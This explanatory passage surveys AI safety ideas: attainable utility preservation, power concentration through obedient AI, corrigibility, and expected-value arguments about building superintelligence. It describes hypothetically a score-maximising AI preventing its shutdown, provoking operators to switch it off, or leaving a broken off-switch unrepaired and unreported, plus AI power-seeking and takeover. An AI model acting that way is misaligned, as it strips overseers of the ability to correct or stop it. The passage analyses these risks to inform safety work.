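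Turner's dissertation tests a way to restrain an agent that has no concern for people. The method, attainable utility preservation, rewards an agent for doing its task but penalises it for changing how well it could achieve various other goals. A factory robot that broke expensive equipment would lose the ability to do many other things, so the method would penalise it even if nobody had thought to forbid the breakage. The agents behaved cautiously in small simulated worlds even when the other goals were random. The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, so it should also discourage an agent from seeking power, though Turner does not claim that it reliably prevents this.

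An AI could also obey a few people perfectly. Their goals would then decide what happened to everyone else, and better technical work on obedience would only make their control more secure. Forethought counts takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by the AI itself. It proposes preparing for this danger early, for instance by spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries.

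A corrigible AI lets people correct it or switch it off, even when its current goal gives it a reason to resist. If it were reliably corrigible, its first goal would not have to be right, because people could change the goal after seeing the results. This would weaken step 5 more than any other middle case would. It would also move much of the responsibility to the people authorised to correct it, who would have to notice mistakes in time and agree on what to change.

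Corrigibility is difficult to build into an AI that maximises a score. If the AI expects 10 points for carrying on and 0 for being switched off, it will score higher by preventing the shutdown. If its designers award 20 points for being switched off, it will score higher by provoking them into doing so. If they make the two scores equal, it has no reason to resist, but also no reason to repair a broken switch or tell anyone about it.

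The reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is 60 per cent confident that the path to safety involves focusing on corrigibility, and thinks the largest obstacle is observing how corrigible an AI is. A commenter disagrees, and thinks that even with a perfect measure of corrigibility, building a robustly corrigible AI would probably take several years and at least one major new insight.

### How large the benefits might be

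The argument implies that a friendly superintelligence would do as much good as an unfriendly one would do harm. Forethought expects AI-driven research to bring very large benefits, which could include much longer healthy lives, better ways for people to cooperate, and enough wealth to give everyone a lifestyle that today's billionaires would envy. It expects AI to produce a century's technological progress in under ten years, though fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments would speed up less.

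But Forethought rejects the idea that aligned AI would then solve every other problem. New weapons might arrive before an aligned superintelligence does. Countries may agree to share power only while none of them knows who will win the race, so they would have to do so beforehand. A friendly AI would also depend on people more than a hostile one. It could design a vaccine or a peace treaty, but people would still have to take the vaccine or sign the treaty, unless the AI overrode their wishes, which might not be friendly. A hostile AI could do enormous harm with a single engineered disease without anyone's agreement.

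Whether the gain would be as large as the loss depends on how good the future would be without superintelligence. Suppose that future is worth 10, a future with a friendly superintelligence is worth 100, and extinction is worth 0. The possible gain is then 90 and the possible loss only 10, so building a superintelligence would be a good bet if it had more than a 10 per cent chance of being friendly. Someone who cares mainly about the people alive now might give the friendly future a much lower value, and the chance of friendliness would then have to be higher to justify the bet.

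A third option is to wait before building a superintelligence. If waiting gave an 80 per cent chance of reaching the friendly future later, and otherwise left people with the ordinary one, its expected value would be 82. Delay would also mean deaths that new medicines could have prevented. Even if those deaths reduced the value of waiting from 82 to 70, building a superintelligence now would be the better bet only if it had more than a 70 per cent chance of being friendly.
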